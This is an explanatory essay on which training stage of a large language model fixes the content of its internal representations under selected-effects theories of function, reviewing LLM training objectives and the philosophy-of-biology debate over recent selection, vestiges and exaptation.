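# Which training stage fixes the content of a neural network's representations

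## Training stages, functions and representational content

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers train it in stages. In the first and longest stage, it learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of examples. Later stages train it to imitate good answers, to give answers that people prefer, and to reach results that a program can check. Researchers often describe the network's internal states as representing things such as a city, the subject of a sentence, or whether a statement is true. According to a prominent family of philosophical theories, what a state represents depends on the selection or learning that produced it. Because the training stages have different targets, applying these theories to a language model requires specifying which stages determine what a state represents, and whether later training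 can undo what earlier training established.

### How training changes a network

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe as whole words, word-parts such as "-ing", punctuation marks and other symbols. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that stay the same from one input to the next, and a large model has more than a hundred billion of them. The activations are the intermediate results, which differ with every input. The network's output is a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program scores this output with a single number, the loss, works out which small change to each weight would lower it, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions.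 This step is called a gradient update. Training changes the activations only by changing the weights. When philosophers ask what an "internal state" of a language model is about, they mostly mean some pattern of activations.

### What each stage rewards

Pretraining uses ordinary text, and its target is whatever token actually came next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the loss as the negative log-likelihood of the text:

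$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

averaged over the training documents. Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, *θ* stands for the weights, and *P<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability the network gave. A token that received a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the loss, and a token that received one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The formula has no place for whether a sentence was true. A false sentence on a web page and a true one in an encyclopedia enter it in the same way.

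This stage produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert notes that a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if writing a list. Llama 3.1 405B Base, given an opening about who was president of the United States in 2006, correctly continued with George W. Bush and then with fragments of web metadata, as a web page might.

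Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. Developers collect prompts with model answers and mask the prompts, so that only the answer tokens count towards the loss. The learning rate is usually one to two orders of magnitude lower than in pretraining, so the weights change in much smaller steps. People wrote most of the answers in the early recipes, but other language models wrote most of the roughly one million examples in Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes. Every training stage has what can be called a success condition, meaning what an output must achieve for the training to reinforce the processing that produced it. In supervised fine-tuning, the output must match the stored answer. Matching a true answer also means getting the facts right, but training reinforces a match with a false answer just as strongly.

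Preference optimization starts from comparisons. People, or a model of their judgments, look at two answers to one prompt and choose the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices, so that it gives every answer a score *r*. They then train the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left(r(x,y)\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

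where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *π<sub>θ</sub>* the model in training and *π*<sub>ref</sub> a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It penalizes the model for leaving its starting point, and β sets how heavily.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a simpler method:

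$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z(x)* only makes the probabilities sum to one, so the ideal result of the stage is the earlier model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Two answers with equal reward keep the ratio they had before, so the earlier stages still determine their relative probabilities when raters have no preference between them. This bears only partly on which stage fixes representational content, because the formula describes outputs at a theoretical optimum and does not specify what happens to the activations that produce them.

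Direct preference optimization drops the separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the practical motive, which is that the usual older method has to hold four networks in memory at once. The new loss works straight from the pairs. For a preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>* it is, in the notation of *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024),

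$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability, relative to the frozen copy, faster than the rejected one does.

With either method, an answer succeeds if the judges like it. What they like depends on who they are and what the developers asked of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank answers by factual accuracy alone. Actual criteria also include helpfulness and harmlessness, and Lambert thinks this kind of training is largely about style. He adds that long answers can seem more trustworthy to a hurried rater.

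Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the judge with a program. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a re-run of the later training stages of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes 16 answers to each of 48 prompts. A verifier scores every answer, and the reward is ten times that score. The update then makes answers that did better than others to the same prompt more probable and worse ones less probable, with a light penalty for drifting from the earlier model. This stage comes closer than any other to rewarding truth, but it rewards agreement with the verifier, so an answer that matched a mistake in the answer key would also be rewarded.

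None of these objectives contains a term for the model's internal states. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) makes this point about post-training, which covers all the weight-changing stages after pretraining. Nobody inspects what goes on inside the model during these stages, or has the access to do so. Training can reinforce an internal state only through its contribution to an output.

In-context adaptation can also change what a model does, without changing its weights. A user puts worked examples, instructions or documents into the prompt, which changes the activations that follow. The effects can be large. Šekrst compared small models before and after post-training and found that, without the special tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak, the post-trained models largely reverted to describing themselves as the base models did. The weights were the same with and without the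 tokens.

### How large the stages are

Olmo 3, also from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few recent models with published figures for every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the computing time. The table covers the final runs for the 32-billion-weight version that reasons step by step before answering. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

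| Stage | Tokens | GPU-hours | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 1,050,287 | 86.3% |
| Midtraining (two runs) | 100 billion each | 29,058 | 2.4% |
| Extension to long documents | 100 billion | 23,497 | 1.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (two runs) | about 22 billion each | 18,070 | 1.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | not reported | 661 | 0.05% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 19 billion | 95,900 | 7.9% |

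Reinforcement learning's share of the hours somewhat overstates how much training it involved. More than two thirds of its hours went to generating answers for the verifier to score, which doesn't change any weights. In tokens, the stage is about a third of one percent the size of pretraining.

The amount of data in a training stage is not a reliable measure of its influence. Šekrst counted how often the stock phrases chatbots use to deny being conscious appear in the training data of two model families. The phrases were common in the small sets of example dialogues but nearly absent from the huge pretraining collections. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning used about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining, yet it was enough to make the model speak in the first person as an AI by default. This shows that a very small stage can determine what a model says on a particular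 subject, though the result may not carry over to the largest systems because the models studied had at most 1.4 billion weights.

The boundaries between stages are also blurry. Midtraining and the extension to long documents use next-token prediction, so they belong with pretraining if stages are classified by their loss. But Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining text to prepare the model for later stages. The order of stages varies too. DeepSeek R1's developers followed a long run of reinforcement learning with another round of supervised fine-tuning, and then with more reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, training for several recent models ends with a stage in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of several specialist teachers, so success there means agreeing with a teacher. A theory on which only recent selection gives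 a function would have to account for this final stage.

### From correlation to content

Representational content is what an internal state is about, and it determines when the state is correct or in error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of why a state has any content at all from the question of why it has the particular content it does. The dispute over training stages is mainly about the second question. It also bears on the first, because a theory on which no stage provides a suitable function would imply that the network's states have no content.

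Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and another part of the system uses the state because of that information. Carrying information is not enough, because every effect correlates with its cause and so carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. If that were enough, representation would be too common to explain anything.

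Use is still not sufficient, because a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose that Joan's belief that there is a cat nearby is whatever state cats cause in her, and that a small fox causes it. We want to say that Joan has made a mistake. On a purely causal theory she has not, because foxes are also among the causes of the state, so its content is "a cat or a small fox". The same reasoning would rule out every other error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it also applies to neural networks. A pattern of activations might correlate with true sentences and, a little more loosely, with sentences in the style of an encyclopedia. When a false sentence in that style activates the pattern, correlation alone gives no reason to call the result an error.

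Teleosemantics is the family of theories that ground a state's content in the function of that state or of the system that uses it. Most of its defenders hold a selected-effects theory of function, on which a thing's function is the effect for which it was selected. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping, which explains why there are hearts now. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function and is failing to perform it. Function therefore provides what the theory of content needs, a standard that an individual item can fall short of. This standard is descriptive, since it concerns what hearts were selected for and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

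The same reasoning applies to cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges. On the selected-effects account, natural selection favoured these cells because their firing correlated with real edges, and the animal used that correlation to guide its behaviour. In the Kanizsa illusion, notched shapes make people see the outline of a triangle that isn't drawn, and the cells can fire where there is no edge. Since their function is to detect edges, they misrepresent the scene when this happens.

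Selection in this sense can happen within a single lifetime. Fred Dretske, one of the founders of the approach, appealed to functions that a state acquires when conditioning recruits it during an animal's life, and other defenders allow for other forms of learning. The theory applies to language models only if it is extended in some such way, and whether gradient updates qualify is disputed. Some philosophers reject the historical approach. The best-known alternative identifies a part's function with its present contribution to what the whole system does, whatever its past. Defenders of selected effects reply that this cannot properly account for malfunction.

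Dretske also found a difficulty that is important for language models. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into low-oxygen sediment, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Whether the magnets have misrepresented the bacterium's surroundings depends on their function. If their function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, they have. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly. Selection favoured indicating both, because the magnets indicated the sediment by indicating the field.

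Ruth Millikan handles cases like this by looking at whatever uses the state and asking what had to be true in the past for that use to be beneficial. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its ancestors survived because enough of those things were food, so on Millikan's account the signal that triggers the tongue means that food is there. But an account that bases content on past benefits can miss what a state most directly responds to. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures in whom a mutation produces a state that responds to red. They enjoy the state and climb a hill each morning to see something red, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. The mutation spreads only because they escape, so Millikan's theory ties the state's content to the absence of predators and leaves out the red that the creatures seem to be after.

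### Which answer does the state track?

The same kind of ambiguity arises whenever a language model answers a question. When a model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, some pattern of activations in the network has raised the probability of that name. Training could have reinforced that pattern because the name was the most likely next piece of text, because raters liked the answer, or because the answer was true.

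For most questions, the pretraining texts contain the correct answer, raters approve of it, and it matches the answer key. Every stage then reinforces the same processing, so observing the model's correct answers can't show which success condition determines the content of its internal states. That requires cases where the stages reward different answers. Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and "Sydney" is the likeliest continuation in the pretraining text because so many people make that mistake. Most raters make it too and mark "Canberra" down. A later round of reinforcement learning uses an answer key that lists "Canberra" as correct.

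Suppose an internal state pushes a model towards naming "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. If the state's function is to track likely text, its content is roughly that "Sydney" comes next in writing of this kind, and the state is correct. If its function is to track approval, its content concerns what raters would choose, and it is again correct. If its function is to track how things are, it represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and is wrong. The activations, the output and the geography are the same in all three descriptions, which differ only in which part of the training history is supposed to fix the content.

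Conversely, a state that pushes the model towards "Canberra" would count as an error if its function were to track likely text, so the model could give the true answer through a misrepresentation. A model prompted to answer like a confused tourist may well write "Sydney", although its weights have not changed. If only changes to the weights can give a state its function, the prompt has altered which states are active and what the model does with them, but not their functions. Whether that conclusion is correct depends on whether anything that happens within a single conversation can count as selection.

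We can discuss what a language model's internal states represent without deciding whether the model believes that Canberra is the capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that these states can be about things in the world, and set aside whether such models understand anything or have mental states of any kind. An edge detector in the visual cortex can represent an edge, and can get it wrong, although nobody supposes that the cell believes anything. Belief plausibly requires more, such as a role in reasoning and in guiding action across many situations. Asking the model whether it has beliefs would not settle the question, because its reply would be a product of the same training. Šekrst's counts show how closely a model's statements about itself can follow the example dialogues its developers chose.

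## How far back theories of biological function look

On a selected-effects theory, a part's function depends on what selection favoured in the past. But selection can favour different effects of the same part over millions of years, and it can also stop. Philosophers of biology have disagreed since the early 1990s about how much of that history counts. Using feathers, eyes and facial expressions as examples, they disagree mostly about what happens to a function once selection for it has ended.

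### Definitions that set no date

Larry Wright started the modern debate with a 1973 article in which he proposed that to state a thing's function is to explain why the thing is there. X has the function of doing Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. Griffiths, in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (1993), gives the example that secreting bile is a function of the liver by this test, but housing parasitic flukes is not. In *Functions* (1993), Godfrey-Smith describes much of the later work as refinement of Wright's idea, although several of the writers concerned have rejected that description.

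Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, found the present tense in this formula puzzling. Wright refused to read "because X does Z" as "because things like X have done Z in the past", which left it unclear how a fact about the present could cause X to be there now. Millikan's own definition puts the cause in the past. Roughly, an item has the function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F partly because of the properties it copies, and if it exists because they did F. A second clause covers the products of mechanisms that already have a function. A chameleon's skin may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produces it has the function of hiding the animal by producing such patterns.

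Millikan accepts an odd consequence of this definition. If drifting molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function, because it would not be a copy of any earlier heart. Millikan compares it to fool's gold, which resembles gold closely enough to deceive people but isn't gold. The comparison works because Millikan offers a theoretical definition, like the definition of water as H<sub>2</sub>O. Such a definition describes what underlies the things people call functions, and it need not match what they would say about imaginary cases. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), defended a similar theory by the opposite method, analysing the concept that biologists use. On Neander's account, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that led natural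 selection to favour the genes for that type of part.

Millikan argues for looking at history because present abilities do not determine a standard. A mouse runs from cats, but not when it is under water or short of oxygen, and we would say that these are not normal conditions for a mouse. Millikan argues that they cannot be abnormal just because few mice are in them, since if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, a vacuum would be the average condition for a mouse but still not a normal one. What is normal for mice depends on the conditions in which their ancestors' behaviour helped them survive. The argument supports looking at the past but does not settle which part of it, and neither Millikan's definition nor Neander's limits how long ago the relevant selection may have happened.

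### Vestiges and changes of use

Many kinds of animal have moved into caves, and their descendants tend to lose their colour and to have small, simple eyes that work badly or not at all. Biologists call this regressive evolution. A useless part still takes resources to build, so it tends to shrink. A trait that persists after selection for its old effect has stopped is called a vestige, and biologists treat vestiges as standard examples of parts without a function. If selection at any time in the past were enough to give a part a function, the eyes of a blind cave fish would still have the function of seeing, because fish have eyes as a result of selection for seeing. The whole species would then have a malfunction, like a person with cataracts, which is not how biologists describe cave fish. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999) classes the human appendix as an adaptation that is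 no longer adaptive, although some researchers now think that it shelters useful bacteria during gut infections.

Changes of use cause a related difficulty. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term exaptation for a trait that evolved for one purpose and now serves another. According to a common account, which Sterelny and Griffiths follow, feathers evolved from reptilian scales because they kept animals warm, and only later proved useful for flying. Some biologists believe instead that selection favoured feathers for flight from the start. Mammals' ear bones were once jaw bones. Bone itself may have begun as a store of phosphate, and the organs that some eels use to stun prey may once have only sensed it.

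An undated theory counts selection at any time, so it allows that feathers are for flying, because later selection favoured them for flying too. But it also implies that functions accumulate and are never lost. Griffiths takes an example from Darwin. Some primates bared their teeth in preparation for attack, and the same movement came to express anger. In humans it only expresses anger, but an undated theory implies that a human scowl still has the function of preparing for biting.

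On any selected-effects theory, a new use that selection has not yet favoured is not a function. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan says exaptations have functions only in Robert Cummins's weaker sense, meaning what they now contribute to the whole system. Griffiths shows how weak this sense is with the example of a piece of dirt stuck in a pipe, which may act as a one-way valve even though that does not explain why it is there.

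The third reason for setting a date comes from how biologists divide up their questions. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen split the question of why an animal behaves as it does into four: what mechanism causes the behaviour, how it develops, what its current function is, and how it evolved. Biologists widely accept this division, but if function is simply evolutionary history, the last two questions have the same answer.

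### Godfrey-Smith's definition

Modern-history theories respond by counting only recent selection. Peter Godfrey-Smith gave the best-known version in "A Modern History Theory of Functions" (1994). Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, reproduces its definition, which has five clauses. An individual item *m* has the function of doing F if and only if:

1. *m* belongs to a family of items, T.
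2. Members of T are parts of biologically real systems of some type, S.
3. Members of T copy a property, or a cluster of properties, C from one another.
4. Items such as *m* exist now partly because earlier members of T succeeded under selection in the recent past, by adding to the fitness of systems of type S.
5. Selection favoured members of T because they did F, and they did F through having C.

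For example, *m* could be one person's heart. Then T is the family of human hearts, the systems S are human beings, C is the muscular, chambered structure that each generation copies through its genes, and F is pumping blood. Clause 3 excludes effects that a heart has through an injury or an implant, because later hearts do not copy injuries or implants. Clause 5 singles out pumping from the other things hearts do.

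Clauses 2 and 4 require the item to benefit a larger system. The philosopher David Buller traces this requirement to segregation-distorter genes, which interfere with cell division so that they end up in more than their share of sperm or eggs. This interference helps the genes spread but doesn't help the animal that carries them, and Godfrey-Smith did not want to call it their function. Griffiths, by contrast, assigns one such gene a function relative to the gene itself. That gene survives in mice even though it is disastrous for animals that inherit two copies.

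The phrase "in the recent past" in clause 4 keeps the theory from assigning functions to vestiges, such as the eyes of cave fish, which selection no longer maintains. The selection that first spread hearts through the animal kingdom happened hundreds of millions of years ago, which is too long ago to count, but selection still removes embryos whose hearts form badly. On a modern-history theory, a trait usually gets its present function from this maintenance selection, which keeps an existing trait in place. Feathers have the function of aiding flight if selection has recently removed birds whose feathers made them fly badly, regardless of how feathers began. The theory also restores a version of Tinbergen's distinction, since a functional explanation cites only recent selection, while an evolutionary one can also cite older selection and accidents.

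Godfrey-Smith does not specify how recent selection must be to give a trait its function. This causes no problem for most traits, but it leaves open when a cave fish's eyes lost the function of seeing.

### Griffiths's evolutionarily significant period

Griffiths published a modern-history theory a year earlier, and its starting point was a fault in Neander's definition. In the wording that Griffiths quotes, the effect that counts as the function must have caused the relevant genes to become a larger share of the gene pool. Griffiths argues that a trait can gain a function while it is becoming rarer, and uses the hawk-dove game from evolutionary theory to show how. Animals compete for a resource worth *v* in offspring. Doves posture and retreat if attacked. Hawks fight, and the loser of a fight between two hawks pays an injury cost *c*, which is greater than *v*. If a proportion *p* of the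 population are hawks, the average payoffs are

$$\text{hawk: } p\,\frac{v-c}{2} + (1-p)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{dove: } (1-p)\,\frac{v}{2}$$

and they are equal when *p* = *v*/*c*. Suppose that *v* is 2 and *c* is 4. If a few hawks enter a population of doves, the doves decline until they make up half of it, and then stop declining because they avoid the injuries that hawks inflict on each other. Avoiding injury is why there are any doves left, so Griffiths counts it as a function of their behaviour, although they acquired it while their numbers were falling.

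Griffiths therefore asks only for an explanation of why the trait's share of the population is above zero. F is a function of a trait if a "proximal selective explanation" of that share must cite F as a way the trait adds to fitness. An explanation is proximal if the selection it describes took place within the last evolutionarily significant period. This period is long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, we would expect enough variants to have appeared for a useless trait to degenerate noticeably.

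The length of the period depends heavily on population size. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so a population of *N* animals produces about 2*Nμ* new variants per generation, where *μ* is the chance that a copy mutates in a way that affects the trait. If *μ* is one in 100,000, a thousand cave fish produce one variant every fifty generations, and a million produce twenty every generation. If useless eyes needed a hundred variants to start degenerating, the period would be 5,000 generations for the small population and five for the large one, ignoring the time variants take to spread. A trait can therefore be a vestige in one population and not in another. Griffiths thinks this agrees with how biologists use the word. Since the period depends on opportunities to lose the trait rather than years, the idea might also apply to faster processes such as learning.

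Griffiths defines a vestige in the same terms. A trait is a vestige relative to an old function F if it has not added to fitness by doing F for an evolutionarily significant period, and a vestige without qualification if this is true of all its past functions. Human tooth-baring is a vestige relative to preparing for attack, but it still expresses anger as well as ever. Similarly, the Maori stopped making fish-hook-shaped pendants for fishing but went on making them as ornaments. A vestige need not have shrunk. A part that no longer serves its old function may survive intact because it has taken on a new one, or because no variants happened to appear. Griffiths therefore defines an evolutionarily significant period by the variants we would expect rather than those that occurred, since otherwise a useless eye could keep its function just because no mutations happened to arise.

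The period must not be too short either. If a temporary change in the environment stops a part from doing its work for a few generations, the part should not lose its function and then regain it. A malfunctioning part should also keep its function, because without it the part would no longer count as malfunctioning.

Neander noticed that a trait might be useful every day and yet undergo no selection because, by chance, no mutations affected it. Griffiths therefore added a counterfactual clause, under which an explanation also counts as proximal if selection would have acted during the period had the mutation rate not been lower than expected.

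Because of the counterfactual clause, Griffiths's definition gives a different result from Godfrey-Smith's when a trait has not varied. In a hypothetical bird species, every individual has the same well-made feathers and flies every day, but no variant has appeared for a very long time. Godfrey-Smith's clause 4 requires success under actual selection, and there has been no such selection, so these feathers do not have the function of aiding flight. On Griffiths's definition they do, because worse feathers would have lost out if the expected mutations had arisen. This holds even if feather mutations are always rare in the species. A low mutation rate lengthens the period within which we would expect enough variants, and if they still failed to appear, the counterfactual clause applies.

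However, the clause conflicts with selected-effects theorists' aim of using functions to explain why a trait is there, because selection that merely would have happened cannot explain that. If no rival feathers ever appeared, selection could not have removed them for being bad for flying. Godfrey-Smith's verdict on the birds sounds strange, but it keeps the link between a trait having a function and being there because of that function.

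### Schwartz's objection

Schwartz thinks both theories make a trait's function depend on recent selection for the relevant effect, which may often not happen. Natural selection needs heritable variation in a trait, and that variation has to affect fitness. A trait that is vital to survival can fail to meet these conditions in the recent past, or it can meet them but be selected for some other effect. Schwartz calls both cases non-selective maintenance, although selection does maintain the trait in the second.

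Selection itself can remove the variation. If losing a trait is fatal, selection favours animals whose development produces it reliably despite mutations, a process called canalisation. Schwartz cites computer models by Wagner (1996) in which genomes evolved to suppress the effects of mutations. An experiment on fruit flies also provides some support. Stearns and Kawecki (1994) estimated how much various traits mattered to fitness, then inserted pieces of DNA to cause random genetic changes. The more a trait mattered, the less it varied afterwards.

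Schwartz concedes that it isn't clear how often canalisation removes all heritable variation, and the mechanism gives modern-history theorists a partial answer. In Wagner's models, genomes with poor protection disappear because too many of their offspring develop badly. Meanwhile, selection is still acting indirectly against animals that lack the trait. Canalisation eliminates recent selection only once the protection is nearly perfect, and only if later mutations do not weaken it.

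The other half of the objection applies even if variation has not run out. Suppose a mutation gives some birds feathers that are less efficient for flying. The same feathers might also hold heat badly, or make chicks worse at getting their parents to feed them, so that the chicks die before they ever try to fly. Or the mutation might leave the feathers otherwise harmless but deform some other tissue, with the same result. In each case, selection removes the worse fliers for reasons unrelated to flight.

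This is plausible because one gene often affects several parts of the body. Researchers studied the Syk gene in mice because it appeared to play a role in B cells, which belong to the immune system. When they produced mice without the gene, most died during development or soon after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Schwartz concludes that selection may preserve Syk for its role in the embryo rather than its role in the immune system. The experiment shows that this is possible, but it is weak evidence that selection for the immune role is absent. Deleting a gene is a drastic change, and a milder mutation might damage only the B cells, in which case selection could still act on the immune role.

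Griffiths's counterfactual clause does not help with the feathers, because the mutations did arise and selection did act. By Griffiths's definitions, the feathers are not a vestige relative to flight, because they still add to fitness by making flight possible, but flight is not their function either, because warmth or feeding explains why they persist. Griffiths admits that traits can survive for such reasons, and leaves it to biologists to find out how often they do.

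Schwartz mainly objects that biologists can rarely know whether recent selection favoured a trait for a particular effect. Few studies have directly measured heritable variation and differences in fitness, and for most traits in most populations nobody has the data. If a function requires recent selection for the right effect, biologists can almost never be confident that an organ has the function of pumping blood, or therefore that it is a heart. They can be much more confident about selection in the distant past. Feathers are strong for their weight and have microscopic hooks that join them into a smooth surface, and there is no plausible explanation for all of these features unless selection favoured flight at some time.

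Godfrey-Smith concedes in the 1994 article that if traits persist mostly through inertia, many statements about functions are false, and that anyone who wants functions to be explanatory has to accept this risk. Schwartz replies that requiring the selection to be recent makes the risk far greater, because it would be surprising if selection had never favoured feathers for flying, but not if it had not done so recently.

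How much this matters depends on what a definition of function is for. Water was H<sub>2</sub>O before anyone could test for it, so a theoretical definition like Millikan's can be correct even if the people who use the word know little about what it describes. Godfrey-Smith, however, wanted to explain the concept's role in science, and biologists do identify hearts with confidence. Schwartz reports a possible defence from David Magnus and Millikan, that biologists simply assume useful traits are under selection, so the theory describes their concept correctly even if the assumption is wrong. Schwartz answers that nobody has produced evidence that biologists assume this, and that they discuss non-selective maintenance openly, often while talking about functions.

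### The continuing-usefulness theory

Schwartz's alternative splits the modern-history requirement in two. A trait has the function F at a given time if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

- At some earlier time, however distant, natural selection produced, modified or maintained the trait because doing F added to the fitness of its bearers.
- Recently, the trait has made an important contribution to its bearers' survival and reproduction by doing F.

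This continuing-usefulness theory handles the cases that led to modern-history theories. The eyes of naked mole rats' ancestors once helped them see, but the mole rats' eyes have not done so recently, so they fail the second condition. Feathers have the function of aiding flight, whatever their origin, because selection must have shaped them for flight at some point and they still make it possible. Under this theory, functional explanations are still a special kind of evolutionary explanation, limited to effects that are useful now or were until recently.

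Millikan and Godfrey-Smith both doubted whether we can say that feathers contribute to fitness by aiding flight if selection is not maintaining them for flight. Schwartz answers with Cummins's notion of function. We can work out what feathers do for a bird by studying how it gets food and escapes predators, without comparing it with rivals that have worse feathers. Millikan and Godfrey-Smith accept that we can identify functions of Cummins's kind without knowing about selection, so they have little reason to object. The condition about past selection then excludes useful accidents.

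Schwartz's theory still has difficulties, and it does not define "recently" either. It also relies on a prior division of the animal into parts. The same evolutionary change might count as a modification of an old structure or as the arrival of a new one, and the old structure gains a function only if the change counts as a modification. The theory also allows a function to lapse and return without new selection, once selection has favoured the effect in the past. Suppose that a cave's roof collapses, and fish whose eyes have long been idle but still work a little begin to find food by sight. Their eyes regain the function of seeing as soon as seeing has made an important contribution to survival, whereas a modern-history theory would require new selection first.

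### Is selection needed at all?

If usefulness can keep a function going without selection, perhaps selection isn't needed to start one either. Buller had already argued in 1998 for a weak version of the historical theory, which requires only that a heritable trait helped the ancestors of its present bearers to survive and reproduce by doing F, even if there was never a rival variant. Other critics have used cases without variation to argue that biologists in some areas can account for functions without appealing to selection at all. Many philosophers also feel that a new trait has a function the first time it helps an organism, before selection can have acted.

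The disagreement is partly about what a function is supposed to explain. Today's animals would not exist if their ancestors' hearts had not pumped, even if no animal had ever been born with a worse heart. Pumping therefore explains why there are animals with hearts, but we need competition between variants to explain why they have this kind of heart and not another. People can accept Buller's theory if they think "hearts are there because they pump" explains why there are animals with hearts, but they will want selection if they think it explains why those animals have this kind of heart.

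Defenders of recent selection can ask more narrowly why a trait persists when it might have decayed. Ancient selection explains how cave fish came to have eyes, but it can't explain why a trait has lasted through the past thousand generations. Maintenance selection or a lack of variants can explain that, but if variants were lacking, the trait's usefulness had nothing to do with its survival. This is the best reason for accepting Godfrey-Smith's verdict on the birds that never vary, though it doesn't answer Schwartz's point about biologists' confidence.

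The recency condition remains part of the standard theory. In 2024, Justin Garson defined a trait's function as whatever the trait was "selected for recently", by natural selection or a similar process. For example, zebras' stripes deter biting flies, which helps explain why there are striped zebras now. Like Griffiths, Garson requires selection to explain only why the trait's frequency is above zero. Among ruffs, which are wading birds, about one male in a hundred mimics a female, and the features that make this possible have functions although selection keeps them rare. But selection need not be recent to explain a frequency above zero; ancient selection, for instance, is part of why cave fish have any eyes. The case for requiring recent selection still rests mainly on vestiges, and Schwartz can account for those without it.

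A newer problem affects every theory that mentions selection. John Matthewson has argued that natural selection comes in degrees, while having a function apparently does not (reported in Kingsbury 2023, *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*). This matters for recency because, when a trait is nearly canalised, harmful variants appear less and less often and selection against them weakens, but there may be no particular generation in which it stops. Modern-history theorists must then either choose a threshold or allow that having a function also comes in degrees.

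The table compares the theories on four traits. Zebra stripes are an example of a trait that selection favoured and still favours, and the eyes of cave fish are an example of one that is no longer used. The third trait is the feathers of the imagined species in which no variants have appeared. The fourth is human tooth-baring, which is no longer used in attack. Its entries in the table are based on the assumption that selection now maintains it because it expresses anger.

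| Trait | Millikan (no date) | Godfrey-Smith | Griffiths | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected and still selected: zebra stripes | Function: deterring flies | Function: deterring flies | Function: deterring flies | Function: deterring flies |
| Selected once and now idle: cave fish's eyes | Function: seeing | No function | No function; a vestige once an evolutionarily significant period has passed | No function |
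| Selected once, still useful, no longer varying: feathers | Function: aiding flight | No function of aiding flight | Function: aiding flight, if selection would have acted at the expected mutation rate | Function: aiding flight |
| Kept for a new effect: human tooth-baring | Functions: preparing for attack and expressing anger | Function: expressing anger | Function: expressing anger; a vestige relative to attack | Function: expressing anger |

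## Whether gradient training counts as selection

Natural selection acts on populations. Birds with better feathers fly better and leave more offspring, so good feathers become more common. A language model in training is a single network with no offspring. Developers may train a few versions and release the best, but choosing among a few whole networks cannot explain the detailed structure inside any of them. That structure comes from gradient updates to a single network. If functions require a population whose members reproduce, no training stage gives a network's internal states a function, and we cannot use a selected-effects theory to determine which stage fixes their content.

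### Retention without reproduction

Several defenders of selected effects, including Millikan and Griffiths, had suggested that learning by trial and error can create functions. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) goes further, defining a trait's function as whatever the trait did that made it spread by copying, or last, better than its rivals in the same population. Lasting better than rivals, which Garson calls differential retention, is enough for a function, so things that never copy themselves can have functions too.

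Garson's main example is the competition between synapses, the connections between neurons. When experimenters cover one of a newborn kitten's eyes, over the next few months most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye, and they stay that way after the cover comes off. Disuse alone does not explain this, because when both eyes are covered, the neurons remain as responsive to each eye as normal. The active synapses seem to drive out the idle ones. Garson concludes that a surviving synapse has the function of doing whatever led to its survival, in this case carrying visual information.

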